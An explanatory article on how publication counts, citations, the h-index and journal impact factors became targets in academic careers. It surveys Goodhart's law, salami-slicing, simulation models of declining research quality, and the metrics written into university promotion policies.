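# Publication counts and citation metrics as targets in science careers

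## Publication metrics, and what it means to say they have become targets

A publication metric is a number calculated from papers or citations and used to judge a researcher, journal or institution. The most common are the number of papers a researcher has published, the number of times other papers cite them, the h-index, which combines these two counts, and the impact factor of the journals that published the papers. Universities use these numbers when they hire and promote, and funding agencies use them when they award grants. Critics say that researchers have therefore learned to raise their numbers instead of doing the work the numbers were meant to measure. They often cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

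A metric becomes a target when the people it measures know that jobs, money or standing depend on it and can do something to raise it. A promotion committee that asks for ten papers sets a target, unlike a historian who counts the physics papers of 1930. *The politics of publication* (2003), a commentary in *Nature*, describes a system in which evaluators already rely on numbers of papers, positions in author lists and impact factors, and each indicator "becomes an end in itself".

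### The metrics and their first purposes

The paper count has no inventor, since papers exist to report results and anyone can count them from a publication list. Jorge Hirsch, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, compared the paper count with other metrics when he proposed the h-index in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (2005). He acknowledged that the paper count measures productivity but objected that it does not measure the importance of the papers.

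Citation counts came out of a tool for finding literature. In 1955 Eugene Garfield, who later founded the Science Citation Index, proposed an index that would let readers follow ideas from paper to paper. The index also made it easy to add up citations, and the total became a measure of influence. Hirsch objects that a few highly cited papers, perhaps with many co-authors, can inflate the total, and that it favours review articles over original research.

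Garfield (2006) recounts in *The History and Meaning of the Journal Impact Factor* that he and Irving Sher devised the impact factor in the 1960s to help choose which journals the Science Citation Index should cover. Choosing by size alone would have favored very large journals, such as the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, which published 6,500 articles in 2004, and missed small journals that are widely read in their fields. To adjust for size, they divided a journal's citations by its articles. A journal's impact factor for 2004 is the number of citations made that year to anything it published in 2002 and 2003, divided by the number of substantive articles and reviews it published in those two years. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had 28,696 citations and 744 articles, which gave it an impact factor of 38.6. The *Annual Review of Immunology* published only 51 articles in the two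 years but had a higher impact factor, 52.4.

These measures were not meant for grading scientists, but evaluators began using the journal's average to stand in for the citations that a new paper had not yet had time to collect. Garfield calls this "rather dubious" because citations are so unevenly spread. A fifth of the articles may account for four fifths of the citations, so few papers have citation counts near the average.

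Venue prestige is the standing of a journal or conference among the people who publish there. Committees turn it into a number by counting only the papers in a short list of venues. Garfield observes that the journals with high impact factors generally include the most prestigious ones. He also quotes with approval the view that the best journals are the hardest to get into and that most of them existed long before the impact factor. In machine learning, which includes much AI safety research, conferences are the venues that matter most for a career.

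Unlike the impact factor, the h-index was intended by its inventor for judging individuals. Hirsch names faculty recruitment, promotion and grants as uses for it. A researcher has index h if h of their papers have at least h citations each and the rest have no more than h. For example, a researcher whose five papers have 40, 12, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h of 4, because four papers have at least 4 citations but only three have at least 5. If the top paper had 4,000 citations instead of 40, h would still be 4. To reach 5, the researcher needs only five more citations, provided that one goes to the fourth paper and four to the fifth. Hirsch himself remarked that scientists trying to raise their h by citing themselves would target the papers just below the threshold.

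He suggested, "with large error bars", that among physicists at major research universities an h of about 10 to 12 might be typical at tenure and about 18 at promotion to full professor. He warned that no single number should decide something as life-changing as tenure, and that h differs between fields. The new members of the US National Academy of Sciences in 2005 averaged 44 in physics and astronomy and 57 in biology and biomedicine. Still, it is easy to read the typical values he gave for each promotion as requirements.

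### Whole and fractional counting

Publication and citation counts depend on how credit is divided among co-authors. Whole counting credits each co-author with one full paper, while fractional counting credits each of n authors with 1/n of a paper. If a paper has four authors and 40 citations, each author gets one paper and 40 citations under whole counting, or 0.25 papers and 10 citations under fractional counting. The four authors' paper credits add up to four under whole counting and one under fractional counting.

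The difference between whole and fractional counting matters once people respond to the count. Suppose four colleagues each write one paper alone. Each has a count of 1 under either method. If they agree to put all four names on all four papers, whole counting credits each of them with 4, while fractional counting still gives 1. The original h-index uses whole counting, and Hirsch concedes that it treats "overly kindly" someone whose high h comes mostly from papers with many co-authors. For cases where the numbers of co-authors differ greatly, he proposed scaling h by a factor that reflects the average number.

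### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist who was chief adviser at the Bank of England, wrote about money that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. Suppose a central bank notices that some measure of the money supply moves with spending, and begins to restrict that measure. As McIntyre (2000) explains in a note on the history of Goodhart's law, financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset that the measure doesn't cover. The bank then controls the measure, but spending no longer moves with it.

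The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, gave this idea its best-known wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a study of the audit of British higher education: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, from which an employer learns less about a graduate the more everybody is expected to have one.

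Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, proposed a similar law in the same decade as Goodhart. He argued that the more a quantitative indicator governs decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. He cited an experiment in Texarkana in which contractors who were paid to raise pupils' test scores taught them the answers to the test. This corrupted the indicator, because the scores no longer showed what the pupils knew, and distorted the activity, because the pupils got worse teaching.

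### Four ways for the link to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which pursuing a proxy can break its statistical link to the goal. Its examples include wind speeds, windmills and school tests, but each mechanism has a counterpart in publishing.

Regressional failure can occur without any misbehaviour. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting on the proxy also selects for noise. A committee that hires the applicant with the most citations gets someone who is probably good and probably also lucky, perhaps because they picked a topic just before it became fashionable. If quality and luck vary equally among the applicants and both follow a bell curve, on average half of the winner's lead over the average applicant is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

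In the extremal case, the proxy holds over the ordinary range and fails far outside it. A scientist who publishes four papers a year may well be doing more research than one who publishes one. But Garfield mentions a transplant surgeon, Tom Starzl, who co-authored more than 2,000 articles, which would be about one a week over forty years. That count presumably has more to do with the size of a clinical team and its authorship customs than with how much more he discovered than his colleagues.

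Causal failure occurs when an evaluator raises a metric directly without improving the quality it is supposed to indicate. For example, a university sees that its best departments publish the most, so it pays editors to turn old drafts and conference talks from its other departments into articles. Those departments then publish more without doing better research, so the publication count no longer distinguishes them from the best ones. This can happen without anyone cheating.

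Adversarial failure comes from people whose goals differ from the evaluator's, such as journal editors who want a higher impact factor. The impact factor divides a journal's citations by its number of articles. Letters, editorials and perspectives don't count as articles, but citations to them still count. A journal with 100 articles and 500 citations scores 5. If its editor relabels 20 of those articles as perspectives and the citations stay the same, it scores 500/80, or 6.25. Archambault and Larivière write in their history of the impact factor that editors discovered they could change their ratings by changing the types of document they published. Garfield thinks the distortion is small and confined to a few leading medical journals.

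*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the essay in which Garrabrant set out the four types, objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that the regressional one doesn't feel like something Goodhart's law was about. The second objection matters for publication metrics because citations would be an imperfect guide to quality even if no committee had ever looked at them. A weak correlation between citations and quality therefore doesn't show on its own that targets have done damage.

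### Salami-slicing and the least publishable unit

Among researchers' responses to the paper count, critics complain most about salami-slicing, which means splitting one study into several papers to publish more. The least publishable unit is the smallest result that a venue will accept as a paper. The complaint goes back in print at least to 1981, when the science journalist William Broad raised it in his *Science* article *The publishing game: getting more for less*. *Publish and perish*, a later piece in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, retells his best-known example, in which James Watson became an associate professor at Harvard with 18 publications, including the paper on the structure of DNA. It adds that most later candidates would need 50 or even 100. Garfield, in *Opting Out of the Numbers Game*, used the phrase "salami science" and attributed the habit largely to excessive pressure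 to publish in quantity.

One might expect a metric based on citations to discourage slicing, since the slices would have to share the citations. Hirsch's paper contains a simple model that allows a check. Let a researcher publish p papers a year, and let each paper gain c citations in every later year. After n years

$$h = \frac{cp}{c+p}\,n.$$

In Hirsch's model, a scientist who publishes one paper a year, each cited four times a year, has an h-index of 16 after twenty years. If every paper is split in two and each half draws half the citations, the total number of citations stays the same but h rises to 20. Splitting the papers again, into four a year with one citation a year each, brings h back down to 16. Slicing therefore raises h in the model as long as the citations per paper per year well exceed the papers per year, and Hirsch reports that citations per paper were the larger number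 in the vast majority of the records he examined.

It is harder to establish whether researchers slice their work into several papers than whether doing so would benefit them. Budd and Stewart note that talk of the least publishable unit has been anecdotal, and they looked for evidence in biomedicine. They took articles funded by the US National Institutes of Health from three months of two leading medical journals, then searched the Medline database for other papers that acknowledged the same grant. But one grant may legitimately fund several studies, so many papers from one grant are weak evidence of slicing unless someone also reads them.

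### Four claims

People who say that publication metrics have become targets are usually making four claims, any of which can be true without the next. The first is that rewards follow the metrics, so researchers with more papers, or with papers in better venues, get the posts and grants. The second is that researchers change what they do because of this. The third is that the metrics stop tracking quality. The fourth is that science finds out less than it otherwise would have, or finds it out later.

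Institutions can reward a metric without researchers changing their behavior in response. A department that always hires the applicant with the longest publication list will fill up with prolific people even if none of them ever wrote an additional paper to get hired. A survey of promotion rules can therefore establish what committees reward, but not how researchers respond. Researchers can also pursue a metric that is barely rewarded, as when doctoral students try to raise a publication count that their future employers hardly look at. The clearest evidence of a response comes from natural experiments, in which a rule change or other event alters the incentives of some researchers but not others, so the two groups can be compared. Long publication records, such as the century of data that Fire and Guestrin studied, are more ambiguous because much besides the incentives changed over the same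 period.

A change in behaviour does not necessarily spoil the metric. Suppose one researcher has ten papers and another five, and both start splitting every study into two papers. They now have twenty and ten, so a committee would rank them as before. If only the second researcher splits studies, they tie, and the ranking goes wrong. The metric is damaged when people respond to it differently for reasons unconnected with the quality of their work. Some responses are even welcome, such as writing up a sound result that would otherwise have gone unpublished. Showing that a metric has decayed requires comparing it with a separate measure of quality, such as prizes or the judgement of peers, at two dates. *The Rise and Rise of Citation Analysis*, written when the h-index was still new, reports a flurry of studies in which the h-index correlated positively with peer evaluation. These studies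 give something like a starting value from which a later decline could be measured.

Showing that a spoiled metric leads to poorer knowledge takes the most argument. A committee that can no longer rely on publication counts may hire worse people, or it may start reading the papers. A study sliced into several papers still adds all its results to the literature, though it takes up more of reviewers' and readers' time. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish mathematically between a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the metric further is useless for the true goal, and a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that which one holds depends on how often the metric and the goal differ by a very large amount. Science can also suffer while the metric still ranks researchers correctly. If counting papers drives everybody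 towards short, safe projects, the ablest researchers may still have the most papers, but the hard problems will go unattempted.

"Suffers" also implies a comparison, and defenders of metrics ask what the alternative would be. Garfield thought evaluators should ideally read each article and judge it for themselves. But he also thought that most of them lacked the time, and that such judgements were hard to reconcile.

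## Models of what happens when papers are counted

Suppose a researcher has ten papers with 12 citations each, so her h-index is 10. She then finishes a new study that will collect 60 citations in total whether she publishes it as one paper or four. If she publishes one paper, she has 11 papers with at least 11 citations each, and her h-index rises to 11. If she publishes four papers that collect 15 citations each, she has 14 papers with at least 12 citations each, and her h-index rises to 12.

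The gain depends on her older papers having more than 10 citations each. If they had only 10, her h would stay at 10 however she published the study. Two papers with 30 citations each would also bring her to 12, so the third and fourth only lengthen her publication list. The most important assumption is that splitting the study doesn't reduce its total citations, though a small loss wouldn't matter. Her h would still be 12 if the four papers had 12 citations each, but with 11 each she would do no better than with the single paper, and with 10 each she would do worse.

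Bornmann and Daniel (2007), in *Multiple publication on a single research study*, studied splitting and citations among 96 applicants for a biomedical research fellowship, who had reported every article from their doctoral projects. The number of articles per applicant ranged from 1 to 16, with a median of 3. Projects with more articles received more citations in total, and the increase was larger when the articles were long. So the example may understate the citations gained by splitting, at least for someone who splits a study into long papers. But the study was observational. A doctoral project that yields 16 articles probably contains more research than a project that yields one, and would receive more citations for that reason alone.

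The example also leaves out what colleagues think of slicing. One astronomer interviewed for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) said that people who do it two or three years in a row get a reputation as salami-slicers. The interviewees disagreed about how common slicing is. A faculty member said that it rarely happens, and a postdoc said that it happens all the time.

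Authors can also split their articles after publication. Google Scholar lets them divide an entry in their profile into different versions of the same article, and *h-Index Manipulation by Undoing Merges* (2016) shows that raising the h-index by splitting merged entries is typically computationally easier than raising it by merging entries.

### Careful and careless labs

The researcher in the example could raise her h on purpose. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that research methods can get worse even if nobody is trying to raise anything. They simulated 100 labs that never cheat and never adjust their methods to get ahead. Each lab has a power, W, which is the probability that it gets a positive result when the hypothesis it tests is true. It also has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for everything it does to avoid false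 positives. Power and effort together determine its false-positive rate, the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is false:

$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1+(1-W)\,e}$$

The labs begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%.

The simulation then repeats the same cycle a million times. In each cycle, each lab starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, so careful labs start fewer studies. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones, and each publication adds to the lab's score. At the end of the cycle, the program draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest, then draws ten again and picks the one with the highest score as the parent of a new lab. The new lab copies its parent's methods, with occasional small random changes.

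Putting different levels of effort into these equations, with power fixed at 0.8, shows why careless labs win:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 cycles | True findings among them | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 8.0 | 88% |

A lab with the lowest possible effort publishes almost nine times as many papers as a lab with an effort of 75. It starts studies 1.6 times as often, and the remaining factor of about 5.4 comes from false positives, which count towards its score just as true findings do.

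When Smaldino and McElreath held power constant in their simulation and let effort vary, effort fell and the share of false findings in the literature rose. When they held effort constant and let power vary, labs ended up with a positive result for every hypothesis tested. They concede that the second case is unrealistic because no lab could get away with it.

Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model, on terms meant to favour it. Journals published every replication, a replication was worth half as much as a new finding, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still collapsed, and forcing labs to spend a quarter or even half of their studies on replication only slowed the decline. To find out why, they compared careful and careless labs directly, without any evolution. With enough replication, the careful labs did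 better on average, but the highest scores went to the few careless labs that escaped detection. A system in which the top performers train the next generation will therefore keep selecting careless labs.

One of the replication results was wrong. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports a version of the model that Kohrt programmed from the written description, without looking at the original code. Most results matched, but in the original program, labs whose replication rate was supposed to evolve always kept their starting rate. In the corrected version, replication increases until nearly all studies are replications after about 730,000 cycles. These are careless replications, which labs produce because journals are certain to publish them. Once effort has fallen far enough, careless new findings bring greater rewards and replication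 declines again. The false-positive rate ends at 67%, the value for minimum effort in the table. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction and kept their conclusions, reasonably, since effort collapses in both versions. Still, the corrected result makes it seem less likely that journals could fix the problem just by making replications easy to publish.

The table alone doesn't show that science suffers, since the careless labs produce more true findings than the careful ones, 8 against 5. The harm is that readers can no longer pick out the true findings, because only 12% of the published results are true. If replication took little effort and someone did it after publication, a community might prefer the larger literature despite its false findings. Smaldino and McElreath don't consider this possibility, and it seems unlikely in psychology, where they cite an estimate that less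 than 1% of research is ever replicated.

### Which assumptions drive the decline

Smaldino and McElreath think that their argument holds as long as either negative results are harder to publish or lower effort lets a lab produce more. The first condition matters more. If journals published negative results and committees valued them as highly as positive ones, the careless lab's advantage in the equations would shrink from almost ninefold to 1.6-fold. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019), Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens explored how common or prestigious negative results would have to become to make a difference.

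The advantage also depends on the low share of true hypotheses. If half of the new hypotheses were true instead of a tenth, it would fall to about 2.8-fold, because careful labs would have plenty of true findings to publish. In *The natural selection of good science* (2020), Stewart and Plotkin adapted the simulation to study how selection could favour good methods, and they model how labs select hypotheses. In the original, effort removes false positives and leaves true ones alone, but in their version it can remove some true positives too. That seems closer to practice, since a stricter test misses more real effects unless the lab also collects more data. By itself, this change puts careful labs at a greater disadvantage, so anything that favours good methods has to come from another part of their model.

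As evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath cite 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, and it did not improve over the period despite decades of complaints. This fits their account, but power stayed flat rather than declining, and it could also have stayed low because large studies are expensive. A more direct test would be to check whether results from the labs that publish the most replicate as often as results from other labs. If they did, selecting for output would not mean selecting for carelessness.

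Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, tests a different part of the argument. Leibel points out that the argument depends on the assumptions that researchers are publishing more over time and that each additional paper reduces quality. For the first assumption, Smaldino and McElreath cite French evolutionary biologists, whose average number of papers when hired rose from 12.5 in 2005 to 22 in 2013. Leibel followed about 90,000 researchers in five science, engineering and health fields through their first ten years of publishing. Those who started in 2011–2014 had 22% to 46% more papers than those who started in 1996–1999, depending on the field, but the number of authors per paper had grown by 39% to 62%. When Leibel divided credit among co-authors, giving first and last authors a larger share, output had changed by between −9% and +8%. The only clear increase, in chemistry and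 materials science, disappeared under other reasonable ways of doing the calculation.

Leibel's finding is a real problem for the simulation, which predicts that labs will produce more and more. It doesn't refute the broader idea that researchers adapt to paper counts, since whole counting rewards sharing papers among more authors, as Smaldino and McElreath note. Leibel also did not study psychology, where much of the worry about false findings began, and careless methods might have spread before 1996. Still, the finding means that longer publication lists are poor evidence that researchers have become less careful.

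### Small studies as a career choice

Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, model one scientist who wants the best career, rather than labs over generations. The scientist has a fixed budget for collecting data and chooses how much of it to spend on exploratory studies, which look for new effects, and how large to make each of them. The rest goes into large confirmatory studies, which test earlier findings. In the model, journals publish exploratory studies only if the result is statistically significant, but they accept many confirmatory studies whatever the result. They are also somewhat more likely to accept larger studies.

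With N_E exploratory and N_C confirmatory papers, the value of the scientist's publication record is

$$V = \gamma N_E + 1 - e^{-\varphi (N_E + N_C)}.$$

Here γ is the bonus for novelty, and φ determines how quickly additional papers stop counting. If φ is high, a committee gives weight to the first few papers and very little to the rest. Higginson and Munafò think that current careers combine a high γ with a high φ, because committees want novel findings and often look only at a researcher's few best papers. The British research assessment, for example, required four papers per researcher at the time.

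A scientist in this position does best by running almost only exploratory studies and keeping them small, with power between 10% and 40%. About half of the published papers are then wrong. As a simplified example, suppose one new hypothesis in five is true, as Higginson and Munafò assume in their main case, and journals use the conventional 5% threshold for significance. A study with 20% power comes out significant 8% of the time, 4% from real effects and 4% from false alarms, so half of the significant results from such studies are false. A study with 80% power comes out significant 20% of the time, 16% from real effects and 4% from false alarms. It is 2.5 times as likely to be publishable, but under a standard test it needs about six times the sample. Many small studies therefore produce more papers than a few large ones, unless setting up a study takes a lot of resources regardless of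 its size.

Higginson and Munafò's result depends mostly on false positives counting towards a career. They calculate that if false positives didn't count, the best sample size would quadruple. The result would fail if committees or journals could recognise a false positive in time, or if researchers whose careers depended most on a few novel papers ran studies as large as everyone else's. Higginson and Munafò note that genomics now demands very strict significance thresholds and large samples, so a field can change what it accepts. They also note that their figure of about 50% correct findings is close to the roughly 40% that replicated in a large project on 100 psychology studies. This agreement only weakly supports their model, because many other mixtures of bad luck, poor theory and selective analysis would give a similar number.

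In Higginson and Munafò's model, science gains if committees consider more of a researcher's output and give novelty a smaller bonus. This may surprise people who want committees to read a few selected papers instead of counting all of them. The harm in the model comes from large rewards for a small number of striking results, not from paper counts. The advice depends on how Higginson and Munafò define the value of science. Their main formula multiplies the number of exploratory papers by the number of confirmatory papers and by the share of all papers that are correct, so it favours an even mixture from the start, though they reached the same conclusion with several other formulas. The reforms mostly produce more confirmatory work. In their example, the power of exploratory studies rises only from about 15% to about 20%.

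### Rewarding results and avoiding risk

Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, adapt a model from the economics of employment contracts. They leave out false positives and assume that the scientific community can judge exactly how valuable each published result is and can reward it accordingly. Scientists in the model still avoid risky projects, even though the measure is perfect and Goodhart's law therefore does not apply.

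Each scientist chooses how hard to work and how risky a project to attempt. A riskier project is more likely to produce nothing publishable, but more valuable if it succeeds. The community sees only the result. If it rewarded everyone equally, nobody would have a reason to work hard, so it has to reward publications more than failures. But it can't tell whether a failure came from laziness or from a risky project that didn't work out, so it penalises risk as well as laziness. The community could compensate by giving very large rewards for major discoveries, but that would leave many hard-working scientists with almost nothing, and scientists dislike risking their livelihoods. Since they largely set their own reward system, through hiring norms and prestige, they settle for more even rewards and more cautious science.

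In a numerical example by Gross and Bergstrom, risk (r) is the probability that a project fails even with full effort, and productivity is effort × r × (1 − r). Productivity is highest, at 0.25, with full effort and a risk of one half. Under the reward system that scientists would choose for themselves, it is about 0.203, or 19% lower. An outside planner who cared only about discoveries could reach 0.25, but the scientists would be worse off.

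Counting papers would make this much worse. If every publication earned the same reward regardless of its value, scientists in this example would do best by choosing projects with almost no risk, which would rarely fail but would produce papers worth almost nothing. Gross and Bergstrom don't discuss this case, but the result follows directly from their equations.

The explanation depends on effort being hidden. If the community could see how hard scientists worked, it could pay them for working and insure them completely against failure, even if it couldn't see how much risk they took. Gross and Bergstrom exclude fields such as high-energy physics, where huge teams make effort visible. This suggests testing the explanation on scientists whose employers can see their effort and pay them regardless of results. If these scientists were just as cautious as everyone else, that would count against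 the explanation. Tenure and long grants offer a less exact test, since they protect scientists from failure without making effort visible.

Gross and Bergstrom's proof covers only the case in which effort affects whether a project is publishable, not the quality of the publication. For the more realistic case, in which effort affects both, they offer a second numerical example and an argument that the same thing should happen. They also treat all scientists as identical and give each of them a single project. A real researcher can combine a risky project with several safe ones, which ought to soften the conflict between effort and risk. Their model builds on Manso's work on executive pay, where the same conflict arises. They suggest that Registered Reports, in which a journal accepts a study based on its design, may help by protecting researchers who get null results, although reviewers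 may reject designs that depart from mainstream opinion.

### Reviewers who adapt

In all three models, journals and committees apply fixed rules while scientists respond to them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery*, let reviewers change their behavior too. Scientists choose between exploratory research and work designed to please reviewers, which takes less effort to produce. Reviewers choose between checking papers carefully and judging them by superficial signs of quality. More reviewer-pleasing papers mean more reviewing, which tempts reviewers to check less carefully, and this makes such papers more likely to be accepted.

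With the numbers Liu and colleagues use, authors switch to work meant to please reviewers once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial, and reviewers become superficial once more than half of authors do such work. The community ends up either almost entirely careful or almost entirely superficial, depending on where it starts. Even a temporary reform can therefore have a permanent effect if it pushes the community past the dividing line between these outcomes, but a modest one may fail because it doesn't push far enough.

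The careful and superficial communities have the same acceptance rate, 65%, so counting published papers does not distinguish them. The value of accepted work falls from 0.65 to 0.39 when the community turns superficial, but only because Liu and colleagues value a reviewer-pleasing paper at 0.6 and an exploratory one at 1. When they value a reviewer-pleasing paper at 1.2 instead, the superficial community's accepted work is worth 0.78, more than the careful community's. They say the model identifies a warning mechanism and is not a forecast, and they call their numbers illustrative.

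### What models cannot show

A limitation of these models is that whether knowledge suffers depends on what the modeller assumes, as Liu and colleagues' two values make unusually clear. Smaldino and McElreath assume that careless labs produce more false positives, and Higginson and Munafò make their assumption in the formula for scientific value. A model can show that a harmful result follows from its assumptions, which is useful because people often get that step wrong, but it can't show that the assumptions hold in a particular field.

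Models are also a poor way to tell explanations apart. Smaldino and McElreath's model and Higginson and Munafò's model both predict many unreliable findings, but scientists in the first never change their behaviour, while the scientist in the second chooses the most rewarding strategy. A literature full of false findings would fit either account. If researchers are responding to incentives, new rules could change their work within a few years. If careful labs have lost out to careless ones, the people who know how to do careful work may be gone, and improvement would have to wait for new labs to replace the old.

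Models also don't show how large or fast the effects are. Nobody knows how many years a million cycles of Smaldino and McElreath's model represent, and they did not report a full analysis of how their results depend on the numbers they chose. *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* (2019), a review of research on data reliability, described the predictions of such models and concluded that it remains unclear whether, and how much, the predicted strategies affect what researchers do. Answering that requires observing people whose incentives have changed, such as researchers in countries that began paying for papers.

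## What hiring, promotion and funding rules ask for

The models assume that scientists with longer or more striking publication lists get the jobs. Many universities' promotion rules are public, so anyone can check part of this assumption.

### Criteria in promotion policies

Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, analysed 532 policies for promotion to full professor from 121 countries. Universities wrote 314 of the policies, and government agencies that set national rules wrote the other 218. Members and alumni of the Global Young Academy, an international organisation of younger scientists, collected them through their own contacts between 2016 and 2023. Two people checked each policy for 30 criteria and recorded only whether each one appeared. Lim and colleagues weighted each country by its number of researchers,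 so their percentages estimate the share of researchers who work under a criterion, not the share of countries that use it.

Under this weighting, 92% of policies included at least one quantitative measure of research output, and 77% included at least one qualitative measure. The number of publications appeared in 62%, the order of authors' names in 46%, and citations in 27%. Policies covering 11% of candidates explicitly warned against misusing publication metrics, as do reform agreements such as the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment.

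The 92% figure overstates how common publication metrics are. Lim and colleagues counted patents, which appeared in 63% of policies, as a quantitative measure. They also left out documents that used vague terms such as "excellence in research" without naming measurable achievements, so their sample could miss a university that tells a committee to read the candidate's work and judge whether it is excellent. This exclusion probably makes the figure for paper counts somewhat too high as well.

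In the Global North, 89% of policies written by universities included a qualitative measure of research output, compared with 34% of those written by governments, of which there were only 24. In the Global South, the share was 61% for both. Policies in the Global South and in upper-middle-income countries relied more on output metrics. Lim and colleagues suggest that countries trying to catch up with richer ones find metrics attractive because they seem simple and objective. But neither the regional nor the income difference was statistically significant once they removed the ten countries with the most researchers, so a few large research systems may account for both.

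Policies for particular fields were surprisingly similar to the general ones, except that engineering policies put more weight on patents, funding and practical impact. But a given number of papers is not equally hard to reach in every field, so a university that applied one paper count to historians and chemists would be asking very different things of them.

### Thresholds

In *Academic criteria for promotion and tenure in biomedical sciences faculties*, Rice, Raffoul and colleagues (2020) looked at whether guidelines that mention publications also specify how many are enough. They drew 170 universities at random from a world ranking, found that 146 had biomedical faculties, and obtained guidelines from 92 of these. Nearly all the North American universities were covered, but only half of the European ones. Two reviewers checked each guideline for twelve criteria.

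| Criterion | Lim and colleagues: promotion to full professor, all fields | Rice and colleagues: promotion and tenure, biomedical faculties |
|---|---|---|
| Research outputs or publications | 97% | 95% |
| Grant funding | 79% | 67% |
| Number of publications | 62% | 35% (a specific number) |
| Order of authors | 46% | 37% |
| Journal | 43% (listed in an index) | 28% (impact factor) |
| Citations | 27% | 26% |

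Publication requirements in the biomedical guidelines ranged from one paper at one university to 53 in ten years at another. Universities that required fewer papers often wanted them in journals with higher impact factors, for example one paper in a journal with an impact factor of at least 10 or two in journals with at least 5. A few guidelines also set a minimum for grant money, from 300,000 to 3 million yuan (about $42,000 to $420,000). Funding agencies look at publication records too, so a long list of papers may help a researcher win a grant that then counts towards promotion.

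Some thresholds reward salami-slicing directly. One guideline accepts an accumulated impact factor above 11 as an alternative to a paper in a journal with an impact factor above 5. A researcher who publishes a study as one paper in a journal with an impact factor of 4 meets neither threshold, but if she splits it into three papers in the same journal, she accumulates 12 and passes. Slicing raises an h-index only if the smaller papers attract enough citations, but it would help her meet this guideline even if nobody cited them.

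Rice and colleagues also checked the 92 guidelines for practices that make research more reliable. Only one mentioned data sharing, and none mentioned registering studies in advance or following reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper must disclose about its methods. Under nearly all of these rules, a researcher who spends a month preparing data for others to use gets no explicit credit, while another paper would count. In this respect, the written rules resemble the reward scheme in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. Careful work can still help a candidate, because it may lead to better papers or a better reputation.

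### The impact factor in North American rules

For *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure evaluations* (2019), McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues collected 864 documents from 129 universities in the United States and Canada and searched them for terms such as "impact factor" and "high-impact journal". They found such terms at 30 of the universities (23%). The share was 40% among research-intensive universities, 18% among those that mainly award master's degrees, and zero among those that focus on undergraduates. Of the 30 universities, 26 had at least one document that supported using the impact factor, four had at least one that urged caution, and none prohibited its use. At 19 of them, at least one document treated the impact factor as a sign of quality.

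At research-intensive universities, these terms appeared in the documents of 11 of 33 life-science units (33%) and 8 of 39 units in the social sciences and humanities (21%). The counts differ by only three units.

McKiernan and colleagues counted a whole university if a single department used one of the terms, which inflates the 40% as a measure of how much universities rely on journal rankings. They also excluded phrases such as "top-tier journal" and "prestigious journal", which might or might not refer to the impact factor, and this lowers the figure. The counting method probably also explains why Rice and colleagues found the impact factor in only 3 of 27 North American guidelines for full professors. They found it in 12 of 26 Asian ones.

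An environmental institute at Loyola University Chicago scored articles by multiplying the journal's impact factor by the number of citations the article had received. Under this formula, an article with 30 citations in a journal with an impact factor of 2 scores 60. An article with 6 citations in a journal with an impact factor of 10 gets the same score, even though it has a fifth as many citations and did poorly for that journal, where articles average about ten citations in a single year. According to the institute's guidelines, the formula gives faculty an incentive to publish in the highest-quality journals, but it measures journals only by impact factor.

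### What committees do with the rules

These studies cover universities' written policies, which may differ greatly from how they decide. Lim and colleagues did not record how much weight each criterion carried, so although teaching appeared in 93% of the policies they studied, almost as often as research outputs, the two may not count almost equally. Rice and colleagues caution that committees may bend the rules in practice.

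Committees may also apply unwritten criteria. Dawson, Morales and colleagues (2022), in *The role of collegiality in academic review, promotion, and tenure*, conclude that collegiality probably matters in these decisions whether or not the guidelines acknowledge it. Even written criteria leave room for interpretation. Morales, McKiernan and colleagues (2021), in *How faculty define quality, prestige, and impact of academic journals*, point out that "quality", "prestige" and "impact" are highly subjective terms. A committee that has to judge the quality of a candidate's research could comply with the guidelines either by reading the papers or by looking up the journals' impact factors.

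Rules can also affect candidates without any committee applying them. If a guideline requires ten papers, a candidate with six may wait a few years before applying or leave for another job. A study of committee votes alone would miss these responses and underestimate the threshold's effect.

### Top-five journals and tenure in economics

Career records come closer to actual decisions, because they show who got tenure. *Publishing and Promotion in Economics* (Heckman and Moktan, 2020) examines the value of publishing in the "top five" journals, using the job histories of economists hired on the tenure track by the top 35 US economics departments between 1996 and 2010. The five journals are the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, *Econometrica*, the *Review of Economic Studies* and the *American Economic Review*.

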